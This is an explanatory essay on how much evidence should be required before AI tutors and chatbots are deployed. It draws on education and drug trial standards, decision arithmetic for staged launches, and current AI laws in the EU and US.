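Companies that sell educational products often pay for the studies that evaluate them. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Rebecca Wolf and colleagues (2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the American government's collection of evaluations. They found substantially larger effects in studies that developers had run or commissioned than in independent ones. They also found evidence that this wasn't simply because the developers' programmes were better.

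A developer can get a favourable result without falsifying anything. It knows which schools will use the product properly, and it can choose a test that suits the product or decide not to publish a poor result. Suppose a company runs four trials of a product that has no effect, each as precise as the average large school trial, and publishes only the best result. The best of four will be about one standard error above zero on average, so the company will typically report a gain of 0.08 SD, which is more than the average programme in the large school trials achieved.

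Software companies have many more results to choose from. If a large platform ran 10,000 experiments in a year and none of the changes made any difference, about 250 would still show a statistically significant improvement by chance.

AI companies hold the records of what people typed and can randomly assign a new model to millions of users. They also decide which outsiders may study those records or run such experiments. An independent team can ask participants to share their records, but only about half of those in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment did so. People with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them.

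Yet some of the best evidence comes from companies or from joint work with them. Walker and colleagues count Google's trials with the education organisations Eedi and Fab AI among the strong studies. MIT and OpenAI reported from their four-week trial that heavier users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier, a finding OpenAI had no commercial reason to advertise. OpenAI also published the inconclusive neuroscience result from its trial of study mode. So companies do sometimes publish awkward findings, but outsiders cannot know how many they keep to themselves.

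Williamson worries that technology companies may become the main trusted source of evidence about their own products because academic research on AI in education has been so poor. Most of the smaller companies that sell to schools offer no such evidence. Apfel reports in *Study*, an article for EdSurge, that the nonprofit EdReports found only one of ten vendors had third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes.

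Company research shouldn't be ignored, because only OpenAI can run a holdback group inside ChatGPT. Readers can reasonably give it more weight if outside researchers chose which outcomes to measure, had the raw data and could publish without the company's approval. A university affiliation on the paper doesn't show that any of these conditions were met.

### Registering, evaluating and publishing

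The main remedies in education are the three rules that the EEF and NCEE follow. Registering plans in advance makes it harder for researchers to report only the best of many outcomes. Independent evaluators have less to gain from a good result, and compulsory publication prevents a company or researcher from hiding a bad one.

The average effect of 0.06 SD in those trials is far below what most of the education literature reports. The rules probably account for part of the difference, but the trials were also larger than most and often used national exams, so nobody can say how much. Medicine offers a more direct comparison. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Registration became compulsory around 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. One would expect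 such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing which outcome to emphasise, though it may also be that the easiest discoveries had been made by 2000.

These rules reduce bias but not random error, so many of the EEF and NCEE trials were still uninformative. Registration also works only if someone compares the finished paper with the plan.

All three remedies exist in AI research, but only in parts of it. Some researchers register their trials of AI assistants, and Vivalt's forecasting study relied on such registered plans. The EEF has commissioned an independent trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning and will publish the result whether it is good or poor. American law requires drug companies to register most trials and report their results, but a company testing its own AI assistant generally has no similar duty. The Medly trial is an example of a common compromise, in which the company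 pays for the evaluation and helps to find the schools.

Meta-analyses need the same discipline, because someone who knows the literature can change the average by choosing which studies to include. *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* (Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues, 2025) found that education researchers rarely register meta-analyses in advance or share the data. Sharing the data would take less work than registration. O'Neill noticed some of the errors just by reading the abstracts of the underlying studies. With a public spreadsheet of every study and effect size, other readers could have looked for the rest before the papers had gathered 3,000 citations.

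## How much evidence should a decision to deploy require?

A head teacher who hears about a new AI tutor in June may have to decide by September whether to buy it, and no good trial will finish in that time. Companies and governments make similar decisions for millions of people. Waiting for better evidence can also do harm, because pupils go without a tool that might have helped them, or a harmful product stays on sale. Education and medicine both have formal standards for how much evidence is enough, and both sets of standards have failed in ways that AI policy could repeat.

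### Standards in education

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main American law on federal school funding since 2015, sorts the evidence for a programme into four tiers.

| Tier | What the law asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong | A significant improvement in at least one well-run randomised trial |
| 2. Moderate | A significant improvement in at least one well-run quasi-experiment |
| 3. Promising | A significant improvement in at least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for selection bias |
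| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that the programme is likely to help, plus continuing efforts to study its effects |

Schools that receive federal money to turn around poor results must spend it on programmes from the top three tiers of evidence. Under government guidance, a study in the top two tiers should cover more than one site and at least 350 students.

The main weakness is that one good result is enough to reach the top tier. In a trial that randomly assigns 350 students to two equal groups, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.21 SD to be significant, which is three and a half times the average effect in the 141 large school trials. A typical programme would therefore need luck to reach the top tier in a trial that size, and if it did, its estimated effect would be exaggerated. A company can also run trials until one succeeds. If it runs ten trials of a product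 that does nothing, the chance that at least one will show a significant improvement is 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Nine studies that found no significant effect can't disqualify the product, although another good study that found significant harm can.

The third tier accepts studies that can't rule out selection bias. The comparison of regular and occasional users of the Goblins math tutor in Arizona might well qualify, if the difference was statistically significant.

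The fourth tier requires no evidence that the programme itself works. A school or company can meet it with supporting research, a plan to study the effects, and a logic model, which is a diagram of how the programme's resources and activities should lead to better results. Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) recommends logic models for AI tools, so that schools track achievement instead of logins and hours saved. Naming the outcome in advance makes it harder to switch to a more favourable measure later and declare success.

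Robinson (2025), reviewing that advice in *NEPC Review*, objects that it assumes schools should adopt AI and neglects what evaluators call dark logic, the ways a programme might cause harm. A school can fix part of this by adding possible harms to the diagram, such as pupils asking their teacher fewer questions, and measuring those too. It would still need a comparison group to find out whether the tool caused them.

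A standard also has little effect if buyers ignore it. Some of the vendors Bellwether interviewed said school districts give more attention to which tools other districts use than to high-quality evidence. Collecting evidence is expensive, so a company whose customers don't ask for it has little reason to pay.

The What Works Clearinghouse rates individual studies. A randomised trial with low dropout can get the highest rating. A quasi-experiment, or a trial that lost many participants, can still get a lower rating if its two groups were similar at the start. These criteria are sensible checks on internal validity, but a study can meet them and still be of little use to a buyer. In 2016 Alan Ginsburg and Marshall Smith examined 27 randomised trials of mathematics curricula that had met the clearinghouse's standards, and found that many had not established what the comparison group was using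 or had tested outdated versions of a curriculum. Ratings of AI tools would go out of date even sooner.

### Standards in medicine

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before a company can sell it. Researchers first give it to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. They then give it to up to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Finally, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before approving a drug.

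Even trials of that size can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But if a drug works, a long trial also leads to deaths that earlier approval would have prevented. Under pressure from people with AIDS, who were dying while they waited, the FDA created a faster route in 1992. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on a proxy, if that proxy is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then normally run another trial to confirm the benefit.

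Confirmation often comes late or not at all. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by this route between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 43% of them. Some of the rest may work, since a missing or inconclusive trial doesn't show that a drug is useless. But patients were taking these drugs without knowing whether they would help.

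In 2011 the FDA gave Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval, on the condition that a later trial confirm its benefit. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI company that promises to study its product after launch has the same incentive as a drug maker to delay the study, because it earns money in the meantime.

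### When to launch, test or wait

The right standard depends on how much is at stake, whether the decision can be reversed, and what it costs to wait. Imagine that a ministry is considering an AI tutor for the next three years. Each year of use is worth +1 if the tutor helps pupils and −3 if it harms them, and the ministry thinks there is a 70% chance that it helps. It could launch the tutor for good, run a one-year trial and launch only if the tutor helps, or launch now and withdraw the tutor after a year if it turns out to be harmful. For the moment, assume that one year is enough to find out for certain, and that the trial is too small to affect the totals. The average results to expect are:

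launch for good = 3 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) = −0.6

trial first = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

launch, withdraw if harmful = 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2

| Decision | 70% chance that it helps | 90% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Launch for good | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| One-year trial first | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Launch, withdraw after a year if harmful | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Running a trial first loses a year of benefit if the tutor helps, while launching immediately causes a year of harm if it doesn't. So a trial first is better than a launch with possible withdrawal whenever

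chance of harm × a year's harm > chance of help × a year's benefit

At a 70% chance of help, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.7, so the ministry should wait for the trial. The two sides are equal at 75%, and above that the ministry should launch and be ready to withdraw. If the possible harm were only 0.5 a year, launching would be better above 33%. If it were 30 a year, the ministry would need to be about 97% sure that the tool helps. A tool that suggests quiz questions to teachers therefore needs much less evidence than a chatbot that acts as a lonely teenager's friend, because it could do less harm.

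The 70% is a judgement, and the ministry could easily set it too high. Someone who took the 39 favourable meta-analyses of AI in education at face value might put it at 95%. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. A tutor that slightly helped most pupils and left a few in crisis might have a positive average effect, but many people would still refuse to launch it.

### Why withdrawal is not always a safeguard

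Launching with the option to withdraw works only if the ministry can tell after a year whether the tutor was harmful. If every pupil gets the tutor on the same day, there is no comparison group, and a fall in exam results could have many other causes. If the ministry leaves the tutor in place for that reason, the expected result is −0.6, the same as launching permanently. A holdback group or a staged rollout in random order would provide the comparison, but the ministry has to arrange either one before the launch.

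Withdrawal must also stop the harm. Suppose a harmful tutor leaves pupils without basic skills, and they go on losing 3 points a year after the ministry withdraws it. The expected result is then

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6

which is again no better than launching for good. If half of the yearly harm continues, the result is 0.3, still well below the 1.4 from running a trial first. Reversing a decision to use software is easy, but reversing its effect on a person may not be. A pupil can catch up on a month of missed practice, but nothing can undo a suicide.

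Companies may also find it hard to withdraw a product that people like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Harm was not OpenAI's reason for replacing GPT-4o, but the protests suggest how users might react if a company withdrew a popular model for that reason.

### Who has to prove what

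The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear, which is common. Of the 141 large school trials, 40% were uninformative. Suppose the ministry's one-year trial gives a clear answer only half the time, and that an unclear result is equally likely for a helpful and a harmful tutor. After an unclear result, the chance that the tutor helps is still 70%, and two years of use would be worth

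2 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) = −0.4

so the ministry shouldn't launch. If the chance were 90%, the two years would be worth +1.2, and it should. Requiring proof of benefit suits the first case and requiring proof of harm suits the second. No single rule is right for all AI products, though a government may still prefer a simple rule that a company can't argue its way around.

In the United States, a drug company must show that its product works before selling it. Companies can sell herbal supplements and vitamin pills without such proof, and to take one off the market, the FDA must show that it is unsafe. Governments mostly treat AI assistants like supplements, since companies can release them without showing that they benefit people.

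A practical argument for putting more of the burden on companies is that they can study their users far more easily than outsiders can. But they may also have legal reasons not to look for harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to common legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because lawyers may later use the documents against them. A company that tests whether its chatbot makes people lonelier risks creating such a document. If the law required every large company to run the test, companies that would have run it voluntarily would no longer be at a disadvantage.

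The evidence required before deployment should be feasible for companies to gather. A start-up can't run a trial with thousands of participants for every new feature, and requiring one would leave the market to the largest companies. The amount of evidence required could increase with the number of users and the severity of the possible harm.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Unclear results are easy to misreport as evidence for either side. In a hypothetical trial with 400 pupils in each group, pupils with an AI tutor score 0.05 SD lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.09 SD. The company and a critic can truthfully report, respectively, that the tutor had no significant harmful effect and that it had no significant benefit. But the data are compatible with a harm three times as large as the average benefit in the large school trials.

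A trial can support a claim that a tool is safe only if it rules out any harm large enough to matter. Medical researchers do this with non-inferiority trials, in which they decide in advance how much worse a treatment could be and still be acceptable. If the ministry would accept a loss of up to 0.05 SD, the whole confidence interval must lie above −0.05. If the tutor has no effect, a trial needs about 6,280 pupils per group (15.7 / 0.05²) to have an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. With 400 per group, the chance is about 10%.

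A decision to deploy should also take into account whether anyone has looked for harm. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found little evidence that particular chatbot design features cause emotional harm across the population. It attributed this to how new the technology is and how many other factors are involved. This is very different from having a dozen large trials that rule out serious harm, although a lobbyist could describe both as a lack of evidence of harm.

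### Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Some people argue that governments should have good evidence of harm before they restrict AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should "meet a high evidentiary standard". The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. This demand is sound, because an effect is defined by the same comparison.

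The best argument for this position is that restrictions can hurt people too. A ban on emotional conversations with chatbots might protect some users and leave others with nobody to talk to at night. The people harmed this way are hard to identify, so they rarely appear in the news. A law can also be harder to withdraw than a product, because companies build their businesses around the law and legislators move on.

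Others want developers to show that a product is acceptably safe before releasing it. Developers profit from an early release while users bear much of the risk, and some harms can't be undone by the time anyone measures them. A good record so far may not be very reassuring either. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the zero-cases formula given earlier, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. But this approach has no natural stopping point, since no amount of testing can prove that a product will never harm anyone, and the people it would have helped have to wait.

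Casper and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to the 2024 essay. They say existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and against those without precedent. A developer can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot insults people, but needs a long trial to learn whether it weakens their friendships. A government that acts only on existing evidence would tend to deal with the insults and neglect the harm to friendships. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and complain that five of the essay's 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The essay's argument could still be right, but those ties are a reason to read it carefully.

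Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to introduce process rules quickly, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reports on how people use a system after release.

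In July 2025 the 17 people who wrote the essay, with three others, published a fuller proposal that came much closer to this. They too warned that industries had exploited uncertainty about tobacco and climate change. They recommended encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to publish more about safety, monitoring harms after release, and protecting independent researchers from bans and lawsuits. The two groups now largely agree that governments should demand information before there is proof of harm. They differ more in emphasis, with one worrying about premature restrictions and the other about delay.

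Neither set of proposals would necessarily show how AI assistants affect people. Most of Casper and colleagues' 15 measures produce documents about the AI system and its developer. The reports on use and impact are the most relevant, but they need not include a comparison group. Requiring developers to keep a holdback group for major launches and publish the results would provide better evidence, though governments would still need to fund other studies to find the total effect of having an assistant.

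The calculation used to decide whether to launch a tutor can also help decide whether to impose a restriction. Requiring a chatbot to show a crisis hotline number to someone who mentions suicide has little downside, so it can be worth doing even if it probably makes no difference. Banning teenagers from chatbots could do a lot of harm if some of them benefit from using them, so it needs better evidence. A government can therefore require less evidence for the first measure than for the second without being inconsistent.

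### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Staged release is a compromise between waiting and launching to everyone. The developer gives a product to a limited group, measures what happens, and expands or withdraws the release according to rules written beforehand. The proposal of July 2025 recommends such "if-then" protocols for AI policy, because people who disagree about whether some evidence will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Committing in advance to act on a bad result also makes it much harder for a company to explain that result away.

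The ministry might give its tutor to a random tenth of schools and set a trigger for withdrawing it. The obvious trigger is a statistically significant harm, but that would often come too late. In the example, another year of use is worth less than nothing once the chance that the tutor helps falls below 75%:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

So the ministry should stop when it thinks the chance of harm is above 25%, long before most researchers would consider the harm proven. A committee could make this a rule by calculating the probability of harm from the trial data and earlier studies, using a method it published in advance.

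Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one significant result for a tutor with no effect rises from 5% to about 19%. Medical researchers limit this problem by setting stricter thresholds for early checks. The rules for deployment also need to cover unclear results. If the company can expand whenever there is no proof of harm, it has a reason to run a small trial that is unlikely to detect any.

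Triggers also have to be based on the right outcomes. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the worries of the people affected, for example that teachers and pupils will defer to a chatbot instead of using their own judgement. Evaluators then turn each worry into something they can observe, test for it under realistic conditions, and keep monitoring after launch. This should produce better triggers than relying on whatever the software happens to record, provided there is also a comparison group.

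### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, prohibits harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. According to *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the manipulation ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. The official guidelines also call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

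This ban directly concerns effects on people, and a plausible link is a much lower standard than a randomised trial. But it doesn't require a company to measure those effects before release. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot that used no manipulative techniques but left pupils less able to write.

The Act places heavier duties on high-risk systems, which include software that scores exams or sorts job applications. They also include systems that evaluate what students have learned in order to steer their studies, so some AI tutors will count, but a general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework probably won't. Providers of high-risk systems must collect data on performance throughout the system's lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The article doesn't require a comparison group or evidence that users are better off, so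 a company could comply fully without knowing whether its tutor helps students learn. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, after a delay reported in CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

A separate code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. The European Commission describes it as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow that chapter must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. A persuasion experiment like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues would be a natural way to assess manipulation. Effects on learning and loneliness are not among the four, though developers should also look for other large-scale risks, including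 risks to public health.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require public reporting of safety evaluations, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the interview study described earlier. The researchers add that current evaluation methods mostly compare AI systems with one another and often don't measure how the systems affect users. Both laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53, for instance, covers risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not cover a model that made a million students slightly worse at mathematics.

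The American laws that come closest to covering everyday use are the new state laws on chatbots. Sixteen passed in the first seven months of 2026, out of about 100 bills in 34 states, according to JCOTS. Most of the proposals would require chatbots to regularly disclose that they aren't human, refer people in crisis to help, and not pose as licensed medical professionals. They would also require companies to report safety figures and harmful incidents, and would give children extra protection. None of these provisions requires a company to show how its chatbot affects users.

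Incident reports can reveal new kinds of harm, much as doctors' reports of side effects do for drugs, but counting incidents doesn't measure the effect of AI assistants. One federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for children's mental health. It would also block state laws on the matters it covers, so children could lose some existing protections while the study ran. A study that only followed children for four years would have the same selection bias problem as the surveys of chatbot use and loneliness.

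JCOTS concludes that Virginia should legislate anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and the companies' voluntary measures have not been enough. It cites the history of social media, where lawmakers waited while companies kept the relevant data to themselves. Its case for disclosure and low-burden protections is strong. JCOTS admits that the policy solutions are untested, and suggests that the commission review the data companies report after one year.

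That review would show whether companies were reporting useful information, but not whether the law had made anyone safer. Reported incidents might rise in the first year because companies had started counting them. Some rules would be easy to test properly. JCOTS suggests a reminder to take a break every two hours, while California requires one every three hours for children. A state could have companies randomly assign adult users to different intervals, then compare how long each group uses the chatbot and how they sleep. If the reminders made no useful difference, legislators could replace them with something better.
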